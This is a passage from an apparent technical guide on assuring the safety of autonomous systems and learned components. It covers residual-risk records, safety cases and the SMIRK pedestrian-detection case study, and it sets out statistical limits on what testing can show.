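One of the ten hazards is failing to brake for a person. A learned function detects people, and a separate monitor checks the path ahead and stops the shuttle when the function has missed someone. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of the function's failures, and every uncaught failure is cautiously counted as a harm, one failure in 100 leads to harm. The function may then fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the hazard's own limit, and allowing this higher rate is the main reason for installing monitors.

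It depends on the monitor working when the function fails. Suppose that 5 per cent of the function's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use the same power supply. Those failures go straight through, and the monitor still misses 1 per cent of the rest:

10⁻⁶ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The result is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, six times the limit. Even a perfect monitor would leave 5 × 10⁻⁸, so improving the monitor would hardly help. The engineers can meet the limit by requiring the function to fail no more than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Alternatively, they can separate the two devices to reduce shared failures to 1 per cent, and halve the function's failure rate.

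With learned components, the shared cause of failure is often harder to see than a power cable. A monitor that learned from the same images as the function will probably miss the same kneeling person. The JRC allows engineers to divide a criterion into parts and validate each one separately, but only if they can establish from the system's architecture that the insufficiencies occur with some statistical independence. The 5 per cent usually gets less scrutiny than the 99 per cent, but for this reason it deserves at least as much.

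Dividing the limit by ten also leaves no allowance for unknown hazards. A supplier could reserve a fifth of the limit for them, which would leave 8 × 10⁻⁹ for each known hazard. The JRC also warns that simply summing residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, since the remaining cases tend to occur under rare and unusual conditions. For example, freezing fog might blind the camera, lengthen the braking distance and hide the pedestrian at the same time, but a sum over ten separate hazards would treat these effects as unrelated. Whether any test programme could demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁸ is a separate question.

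### The record of accepted residual risk

Once the safety measures are in place, somebody has to accept the residual risk. In the EU, the approval authority deems this risk acceptable when a vehicle type enters service, while the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety over its lifetime. Neither the authority nor the official who signs for a US agency under OMB's rules is likely to be among the people exposed to the risk. This is hard to avoid, since a town can't ask every pedestrian for consent, but a written record at least shows who accepted the risk, on whose behalf, and why.

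*Risk Management Core* (2023) offers a starting point. It ties each identified risk to its acceptance criteria, of which there may be several, and then compares the actual residual risk with them. This takes some modelling, because the criteria come in different forms, such as deaths per year or a general positive balance. For the school crossing, the town's record might read as follows:

| Item | Entry for the school crossing |
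|---|---|
| Risk and who bears it | 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per pupil per year with the signal installed; 200 pupils |
| Owner | The director of operations, who can withdraw the shuttles |
| Reasons | Below the MEM limit; a footbridge would cost 40 times its benefit |
| Assumptions | 200 pupils crossing twice a day; shuttles at 20 km/h or less; at most 1 per cent of failures shared with the monitor |
| Consultation | School and parents' council; they asked for 15 km/h at the start and end of the school day, and the town agreed |
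| Expiry | 12 months after signature, or at the next change to the detection model if that comes first |
| Triggers for early review | Any contact with a pedestrian; a tenth more pupils; a failure that disables the function and the monitor together; a cheaper protective measure |

The owner must be able to stop the service, because otherwise they can monitor the risk but not act on it. The reasons for accepting the risk must include the measures the town rejected and what they would have cost, so that a later reader can tell whether a fall in price now justifies them. HSE expects companies to keep even good practice under review, since new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

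Assumptions are the part of the record most likely to fail unnoticed, so each should be specific enough to check, such as "200 pupils" rather than "normal pedestrian traffic". The expiry date is there for changes that the triggers don't cover. It works only if something happens by default when the date passes, such as the shuttles slowing to walking pace at the crossing.

### When no failure rate is credible

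All of this assumes that someone can estimate a rate, at least roughly. Nobody can do so for the worst harms that developers of frontier models worry about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. There are no past cases to count, the outcome depends on what malicious people decide to do, and each new model differs from the last.

A limit for such a risk would be easy to write down. If HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 5,000 people would be intolerable above 1 in 500,000 a year. HSE confines its criterion to major industrial sites, and proportional scaling is only one possible choice. The bigger obstacle is that no one could tell whether a model met the limit, because an estimate of 1 in 500,000 would be a guess.

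Developers have mostly responded by setting goals in terms of capability. A *capability threshold* describes something a model might be able to do, and the developer commits to certain safeguards once a model can do it. For example, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the "High" threshold for biology at giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Before release, a model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development.

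These thresholds resemble integrity levels more than a fatality rate. The severity of the possible harm determines how strong the protection must be, and nobody calculates how often the harm will occur. Integrity levels, however, rest on decades of experience showing which methods produce reliable equipment. No comparable experience links a particular set of safeguards on a language model to a level of risk, so "sufficiently minimise" remains a judgement made by the company that profits from the release.

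According to HSE, a company that follows established good practice can largely skip explicitly weighing risk against cost, but a company with no established good practice to follow has to do that weighing itself. Frontier developers are in the second situation. HSE adds that a practice universal in an industry isn't necessarily good practice, so pointing out that competitors use similar safeguards would not be enough.

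A goal can be testable without stating a rate. Almost no evidence could refute "The model is safe against misuse". A better goal (also invented for illustration) would be that novices with access to the model do no better at a set of laboratory planning tasks than novices with a search engine, and that no team of ten specialists gets past the safeguards within 500 hours of trying. Either part could turn out to be false, and the 500 hours measure how difficult an attack is, as in security work. The record of accepted risk needs the same entries as the one for the school crossing, but should expire sooner because a published method of attack could cut the 500 hours to five. It would have to list almost everyone as bearing the risk, and would usually have no consultation to report.

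## Building a safety case that links claims to requirements, tests and evidence

The record for the school crossing assumes that at most 1 per cent of the detection function's failures also disable the monitor. The safety case should give the director who signs the record a reason to believe this. A good safety case links each safety claim to a requirement, a test of that requirement and a result, so that a reader can follow the links in either direction. Engineers call this *traceability*. It lets other people check an argument but does not guarantee that the argument is correct.

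### The parts of a safety case and two ways to draw them

The argument for the robot cell was short, but it already had all the usual parts.

| Part | What it is | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false and needs support | The hazard arises less than once in 200 years |
| Strategy | The reasoning that connects a claim to what supports it | Show how often each device fails, then multiply the rates |
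| Context | The conditions to which the claim applies | A lit hall, one type of arm, usual work clothes |
| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without proving it | The camera and the mat fail independently |
| Evidence | A record that supports a claim | Test records for each device |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt any of the other parts | One laptop can reconfigure both devices |

A safety case can have hundreds of claims, so engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims are called goals and appear as rectangles. Strategies are parallelograms, pieces of evidence are circles, and assumptions are ovals. A diamond below a goal marks a branch that nobody has argued yet.

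The consultancy Adelard developed the other common notation, *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument in CAE as a rule that connects a claim to what we know or assume. A GSN strategy has roughly the same purpose, but in practice it is often only a heading, such as "argue over each hazard", which doesn't explain why the hazards on the list are enough. Writers can make the same mistake in CAE, though the notation makes it a little harder. Since 2021 the GSN standard has also included symbols for challenges to an argument, called defeaters, so either notation can show them.

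### One complete chain, from a hazard to a claim

Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full, but a Swedish research project has done so. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the safety case, code and data for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

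| Link | Entry for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| Safety goal and system requirement | Emergency braking starts if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement on the learned component | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than 4 seconds away |
| Measurable requirement on the model | Miss at most 7 per cent within 50 metres |
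| Requirement on the data | Include every type of pedestrian in the ODD |
| Test | 92,592 images from within 50 metres, showing figures absent from training |
| Result | 2,927 misses, or 3.2 per cent |
| Claim | The component meets its safety requirements in the ODD |

The data came from eight simulated people, each of whom walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios. The project used three to develop the model, two for the developers' own tests, and the other three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for verification. If the same person had appeared in both training and verification, the model could have passed by recognising a familiar figure. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the model carried out the verification.

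The 7 per cent limit is probably the weakest part of this chain. The requirement above it covers "all valid scenarios", but Borg and colleagues adapted the numerical limits mainly from earlier research. They checked that the system could meet the limits but didn't derive them from an acceptable rate of injury, which is how the shuttle engineers set their limit for needless braking. Missing a person in one image also doesn't necessarily mean missing them altogether, because the camera takes ten images a second and the system may need to detect the person in only one.

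### What SMIRK's monitor prevents and what it costs

SMIRK's other hazard is *ghost braking*, an emergency stop for something that isn't a pedestrian. The project rated the driver's ability to counteract it as very low, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. To reduce ghost braking, the engineers added an *out-of-distribution monitor*, which rejects images unlike those in the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so if the average squared error exceeds 0.004, the system treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake. The monitor doesn't check objects closer than 10 metres, where it proved unreliable.

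The verification results with and without the monitor were as follows.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

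The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, and the monitor corrects this. Within 80 metres, the monitor cuts false detections from 330 to 23 but raises missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. About half of the 330 were children. The detector had found them, but its boxes overlapped too little with their true outlines to count. Braking for them would have been right. The trade-off could still be worthwhile, since drivers can't easily undo a needless emergency stop. Judging that requires knowing how often a real car meets pedestrians and how often it meets traffic cones. The test images can't show this, because 97 per cent of them contain a pedestrian.

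The averages also don't show how misses differ between the people in the images. All 2,762 of the additional misses occur within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them are images of men. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, who went through the same scenarios as the other two figures. About a third of the images within 50 metres should therefore show him, and the system with its monitor misses him in at least 8 per cent of those. That is above the 7 per cent limit, although the overall figure is 3.2 per cent. He is probably missed more often because his clothes look unlike those of the three people in the training data, much as the winter jackets did in the robot cell.

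Borg and colleagues looked separately at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that the requirements still held for them. They published the figures for men but didn't comment on them. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the worker in all four scenarios that included him, so it's unclear how much the missed images matter. But SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one bad image could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

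### The stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in six stages. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and AMLAS supplies a GSN pattern to fill in for it.

| Stage | What it must produce, besides its part of the argument |
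|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the learned component has to meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the data were made; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
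| 5. Verification | Independent test results or formal proofs; a log showing that developers had no access to the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | A log of the errors to expect; results of testing the component inside the whole system |

Engineers repeat stages whenever a later one exposes a problem. For example, if the model fails in bright sunlight, they may have to return to stage 3 and collect more images. Even for SMIRK's small ODD, the method led to 34 documents, data sets and other items.

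AMLAS differs most from older software methods in Stage 3, because the data partly take the place of a specification. Engineers must show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes impractical. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps, but engineers must identify them and explain why they are tolerable. Accuracy depends on the people who label the data. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

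Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data have the task of finding realistic conditions in which the model fails. They must keep these data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the failures on those particular examples without fixing the general weakness.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument explicitly assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct, and those requirements should already include the risk acceptance criteria. The method was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits a pedestrian detector but is a poor fit for a general-purpose language model.

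### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, covers the whole product. It was first published in 2020, with a third edition in March 2023. The developer must write a safety case, and the standard largely lists topics the case must address, with examples and common pitfalls. The topics range from the ODD and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. Some are mandatory, but the developer can omit others by giving a written reason. An assessor independent of the project checks the case. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators tied to the claims, so that data from operation can show when a claim is failing.

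UL 4600 sets no limit on crashes and no required number of test kilometres, because Philip Koopman, its principal author, and his colleagues wanted it to work for technologies that didn't exist yet. A developer could therefore conform with a weak acceptance criterion if the assessor accepts the argument for it. The standard's long lists of topics make it harder to overlook something, but they can tempt people to write a paragraph on each topic without thinking any further.

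ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is narrower, covering only AI inside road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle, analyse how the component's outputs could be inadequate, and put the results into an assurance argument. They also have to plan for monitoring after release. This process is close to the one in AMLAS but connects the component more firmly to the rest of the vehicle. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than a full standard, but must later convert or withdraw.

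### When nobody knows the right answer

SMIRK's tests rely on a simulator that provides the exact position of each pedestrian. Many AI systems have no such *ground truth*. For example, good doctors may disagree about whether a language model's draft advice for patients is safe. Lee and colleagues point out that developers in this position usually argue that the system is no worse than the people or software doing the work now, and use substitutes for ground truth, such as expert consensus.

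Their framework offers reusable templates for such arguments. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and combines them into patterns for recurring problems: comparison with a baseline, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold. This should at least make it clearer when two companies use the same word for different claims. The case study concerns software that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it is not yet known how well the templates work where people could be injured.

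In an invented example of a comparative argument, three doctors read 1,000 replies drafted by a model and 1,000 written by clinic staff, without knowing which are which. They judge 12 of the model's replies and 15 of the staff's to be potentially harmful. The claim is that the model adds no risk compared with the staff. The context has to specify the baseline, including which staff wrote the replies, in which months and how busy they were. One assumption is that the doctors can recognise a harmful reply. One defeater is that fluent writing may make them more lenient, and another is that the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

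Even if all this holds, the argument supports only the claim that the system is no worse than the existing service. Often nobody has formally assessed that service either, as Lee and colleagues note, so any faults it has carry over into the comparison. The clinic still needs one of the rules from the previous section to decide whether 12 harmful replies in 1,000 are acceptable.

### How a chain breaks

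The requirement for SMIRK is that, in 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, it misses the pedestrian in at most one image. The test table, in a separate document, accepts 97 per cent, and SMIRK achieved 97.7 per cent with the monitor. It therefore passed the test but failed the requirement, yet the published conclusion is that it met all requirements. Traceability is meant to make such mismatches easy to find by comparing the two thresholds.

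A test can also use the right number and still fail to check the requirement. In the 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, a pass meant only that SMIRK started to brake. It did so every time, so all 25 drives passed, even though the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of those two, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second when a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards it, and it hit the pedestrian at 15.99. Hard braking for the second or so before the collision should have cut the speed by several metres per second, so something other than the detector may have gone wrong.

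A failed assumption is harder to notice. All of SMIRK's evidence depends on the assumption that it operates in daylight. An early version of the monitor examined the whole image and seemed promising at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it couldn't tell a cone from a person, so the engineers restricted it to the area around the detected object. The monitor now runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it wouldn't run if dusk made the detector miss someone. This does no harm in a simulator where the sun stays overhead, but it would on a road. AMLAS requires engineers to monitor such assumptions during operation, and Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

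Test results apply only to the combination of model, monitor, thresholds and hardware that was tested, so the safety case should identify that combination exactly. SMIRK's detector alone has a miss rate of 0.18 per cent, but quoting that figure for the version with the monitor would be wrong by a factor of almost 18. Retraining only the detector would also make the monitor's results out of date, because the monitor examines whatever area the detector marks. Identifying the exact combination is difficult for a company that builds on another company's language model. Lee and colleagues warn that the supplier may change the model without notice, which would make the evidence out of date even if the company had changed nothing.

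Software can catch some of these breaks. For example, a release system can automatically block a new model version that has no test results or no record of its training data. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. Most dealt with one part of the problem, such as detecting drift or keeping records, and rarely connected operating data, the model's history, the people responsible and the evidence of compliance. Few tested their mechanisms in realistic production conditions. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set, but the choice of studies probably doesn't explain the lack of realistic tests.

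### Confirmation bias and paperwork

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Nimrod Review of 2009. The dangerous design had been in the aircraft for decades, and the safety case was the best opportunity to find it.

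Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as a document to finish. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without checking it properly.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad project. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that writing a safety case invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is safe. She wants them to look for ways it could be dangerous, early enough to change the design. Leveson recommends her own method, but her objection doesn't depend on it, because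 a company usually writes its safety case after it has spent the money and wants permission to sell.

SMIRK offers mild support for her view. Its developers had no product to sell and published everything, including the unfavourable numbers. They also held two formal inspections of their specifications, in which each reviewer read the document alone before the group met. The mismatch between 99 and 97 per cent still remained, probably because the reviewers checked whether each document was sound and nobody was assigned to show that the conclusion was false.

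### Defeaters, independent review and Assurance 2.0

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that risk was the subject. He also wanted them to be shorter, easier to read and written by the organisation that operates the equipment. Someone still has to challenge a safety case, although a shorter one makes this easier.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask the writers of a safety case to search actively for defeaters, record them, and build counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking such cases by computer, refers to two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as the system often failing to detect a construction worker. An *undercutting* defeater is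 a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, SMIRK's drives counted as passes whenever braking began, which removes a reason to believe that the car can avoid a collision but doesn't show that it can't.

The writers then have to deal with each defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI model won't enable serious cyber misuse. One claim in the argument is that the developer's monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, and a defeater challenges the evidence for this claim. The developer can refute the defeater, reduce its effect by changing the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. An accepted doubt becomes part of the residual risk, and whoever approves the release should see it.

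Assurance 2.0 also includes *confirmation measures*, which express how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of them goes back to John Maynard Keynes:

support = log (probability of the claim given the evidence ÷ probability of the claim before)

Suppose a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that SMIRK's monitor accepts pedestrians whatever they wear (the probabilities here are invented). A test with one businesswoman would succeed with probability 0.99 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. Success raises the reviewer's probability only to 0.52, and the support is about 0.05. A test with builders, nurses and people in raincoats might also succeed with probability 0.99 if the claim were true, but only 0.1 if it were false. Success then raises the probability to 0.91, and the support is about 0.6. A test provides little support if it would be almost as likely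 to succeed with the claim false, however many images it includes.

Deciding how much support is enough is harder. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold, presumably because it depends on the use. The probabilities are also judgements. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that a range of proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments can give implausible results. The calculation seems most useful for comparing two possible tests before paying for them, and least useful as a final score.

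Independent review is the older remedy, though the Nimrod had it in name only. It works better when reviewers have time, access to the raw results, a duty to look for defeaters and authority to delay approval. It also helps if contributors put their names to their work. In the SMIRK project, industrial partners were so worried about liability that the researchers largely removed the record of who had contributed what. That may be acceptable for a simulator, but with a real vehicle, reviewers would have nobody to answer their questions.

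### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing accident numbers for teams that write a safety case and similar teams that don't. Such an experiment would be very hard to run, because serious accidents are rare and researchers can't assign regulations to companies at random.

Supporters of safety cases often cite the North Sea. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation, and the industry's record later improved. But responsibility for offshore safety also moved to a different regulator, and companies installed better shutdown valves, so the improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone. Civil aviation became extremely safe mostly through detailed rules and lessons from accidents,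 without requiring an explicit safety case for each aircraft. The US Navy hasn't lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began in 1963, and SUBSAFE relies on strict, verifiable evidence for each critical part rather than on a written argument. Aviation and SUBSAFE show that other approaches can work, but both had decades of experience with similar designs, which makers of learned components lack.

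In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven benefits claimed for safety cases, and found counter-evidence and caveats as well as support. Much of the support came from experience rather than controlled comparison. Many practitioners report that writing the argument exposed gaps in their thinking. This is plausible and fits the example of SMIRK, where an outsider can find the problem with the construction worker because the full case was published. A confidential case, read by a few people under time pressure, may not have the same effect.

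The argument for requiring safety cases therefore rests mainly on the lack of a better alternative for new technology. Nobody yet has the experience needed to write detailed rules, and without an argument, readers have to guess what test results are supposed to prove. This justifies asking for a safety case, but not treating its existence as evidence of safety.

### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Choose one severe hazard and follow it down to a test result. Is every link there?
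2. Is the limit the same in the requirement, the test and the conclusion, and does it follow from the accepted level of risk?
3. Would the test have failed if the claim were false?
4. Do the results hold for each group of people at risk, or only on average?
5. Do they come from the exact model, monitor, thresholds and hardware now in use?
6. Who or what checks each assumption during operation, and what happens when one fails?
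7. Which defeaters did the writers find, and which did they accept as residual doubts? If there are none, who looked?
8. Did anyone outside the project try to prove the case wrong, and could that person have stopped the release?

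## Working out how much risk the test evidence can rule out

A test can check the right thing and still be too small to support a safety claim. Suppose the robot cell's camera has detected each of 1,000 people who entered. That result fits the claim that the camera misses one entry in 10,000, but a camera that misses one in 1,000 would also produce it more than a third of the time. A test with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and for rare harms this limit is usually far above the safety goal.

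### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, engineers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If p were above 3/n, n entries without a miss would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For the camera's 1,000 entries, the upper limit on p is 0.3 per cent, 30 times the claimed rate. To support the claim, the engineers need 30,000 entries without a miss, which would take six years of ordinary use or a very long series of staged entries.

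Failures during the test raise the numerator, to about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The engineers should fix n in advance, because the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds if they extend the test whenever they dislike the result.

### Rare harms

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

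For the town's 50 shuttles, which run 200,000 hours a year between them, the safety goals from the earlier example would require the following:

| Goal | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hard braking | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| Failures of the detection function, before the monitor acts | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 15 |
| Deaths (the EU's indicative figure) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 150 |
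| Harm from one of the ten hazards | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 1,500 |

Only the first goal is within reach of a test programme. Splitting a goal among components seems to offer a way out. The engineers could show in 3 million hours that the detection function fails less than once in a million hours, and stage 300 failures to show that the monitor catches 99 per cent of them. Multiplying the two limits gives 10⁻⁸. (Each limit has its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product is nearer 90 per cent.)

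However, this works only if the function and the monitor fail independently. Staged failures can't show that they do, because they include only failures that somebody thought of. The engineers would have to wait for real failures of the function to learn how often these also disable the monitor. At one failure per million hours, observing 300 would take 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the whole shuttle, so the independence has to come from the design.

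### Three assumptions, and what an update does to them

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but SMIRK's 92,592 close-range test images came from only 1,848 runs of about 50 images each. A detector that recognises a person in one image will probably recognise the same person a tenth of a second later. If the detector had missed nobody, the limit would be somewhere between 3 in 92,592, which counts each image as a trial, and 3 in 1,848, which counts each run as a trial and is about 50 times higher.

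Test conditions must also represent the conditions of use. If fog makes up 1 per cent of the shuttles' operating hours and all the testing took place in clear weather, the tests cannot rule out that the shuttles fail every time they run in fog, however many hours the tests cover.

The last assumption is that the software stays the same. Strictly, an update resets n to zero. If the town's supplier updates the shuttles every three months, each version collects 50,000 hours, and a record with no deaths rules out a death rate above 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That limit is 600 times the EU's indicative figure, and it will be no lower after ten years of such updates.

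Few engineers apply the rule this strictly, and they have good reasons not to when the change is small. They can replay recorded inputs through the new version and check whether its outputs differ from the old version's. This works well for a detector, because the camera would have recorded the same images whatever the detector reported. It works less well for a driving function, because if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the cars behind would have reacted differently and the rest of the recording no longer applies. Other evidence from the old version counts only if engineers can argue that the new version is at least as good.

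### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can include such an argument because it combines prior knowledge with the test result. Its usual form requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody knows enough to assign all of these, so analysts often choose a convenient distribution, and its shape can determine the conclusion.

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues at City University London set out *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011. With this method, engineers need to state only the belief they can defend. They then calculate with the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it.

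Suppose the shuttle's engineers are 90 per cent confident, from design reviews and component tests, that the rate of deaths is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. They want 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁷. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ with probability 0.9, and otherwise just above 10⁻⁷, where a shuttle that misses the goal has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After t hours without a death, the odds that the shuttle meets the goal are:

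odds = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(9 × 10⁻⁸ × t)

A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 8.3 million hours. Other starting points give very different results:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Death-free hours needed | Years of service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 164 |
| 80% | 17 million | 87 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 42 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

Good prior knowledge can therefore eliminate most of the testing, but 42 years is still too long. In the last row, the engineers had all the confidence they needed before the test began, so a reviewer should ask where it came from. It can't come from the same test hours, because that would count them twice. A prior confidence of 50 per cent requires slightly more testing than the 30 million hours from the rule of three. This can happen because the two methods define confidence differently.

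A single death can also undermine the prior belief. In the worst case, the engineers' 90 per cent confidence rested entirely on the possibility that the shuttle never kills anyone, and the death rules that out. The confidence they can guarantee then falls to zero unless they can also defend a lower limit on the death rate.

For an update, the prior belief would be that the new version is no worse than the old one. Replayed recordings and a small, well-understood change can support that belief. It has less support when a network has been retrained, because the network's behaviour can change in situations that nobody intended to affect.

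### Simulation, test tracks and shadow mode

Simulation helps most with situations that are rare on the road. Suppose a shuttle meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once every 100 hours. The fleet would need 50 years to meet 100,000 of them, but a simulator can run that many encounters in days. If none ends in a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 collisions per 100,000 encounters, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour from this situation. Strictly, this limit applies only to the simulated shuttle.

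On a test track, the engineers might repeat the encounter 300 times with a real shuttle and a dummy. If no collisions occurred, the results would rule out collision rates above 1 per cent. They couldn't directly confirm the simulator's much lower figure of 0.003 per cent, so ruling out rates between 0.003 and 1 per cent depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

A better comparison uses quantities that every run produces, such as how far away the shuttle detects the dummy, when it brakes and where it stops. The engineers should decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept, and compare runs that nobody used to tune the simulator, including some near-collisions. Checking stopping distances this way would probably have exposed whatever let SMIRK's simulated car hit a pedestrian at almost full speed.

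A simulator can also be credible for one purpose but not for another. It may reproduce braking on a wet road accurately but simulate fog that affects a detector very differently from real fog. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles therefore include fitness for purpose among the criteria for assessing a simulator, along with capability, accuracy, correctness and usability.

*Shadow mode* means running a component on live inputs without letting its outputs control the system. Engineers can then collect evidence under real conditions before they trust the component, and its mistakes hurt nobody. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) call such outputs "safe probes" for building statistical evidence. Engineers still need a way to find out which outputs were wrong. In the robot cell, the floor mat could provide this check for a new camera model. On the road, a car might compare the new detector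 with its radar, but both could miss the same person.

Shadow mode is better for testing detection than for testing driving. If a shadow driving function would have turned left while the car went straight on, nobody can observe what would have happened after the left turn. Engineers then have to simulate it, so the evidence again depends partly on the simulator's credibility.

### CUBICS and the pedestrian in the fog

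A single failure rate for all conditions can hide the conditions in which a component fails more often. The CUBICS method, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich, divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each.

Herd and colleagues tested it on a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They measured *recall*, the share of people in the images that the detector finds. For each situation, the calculation needs only the number of people found and the number missed:

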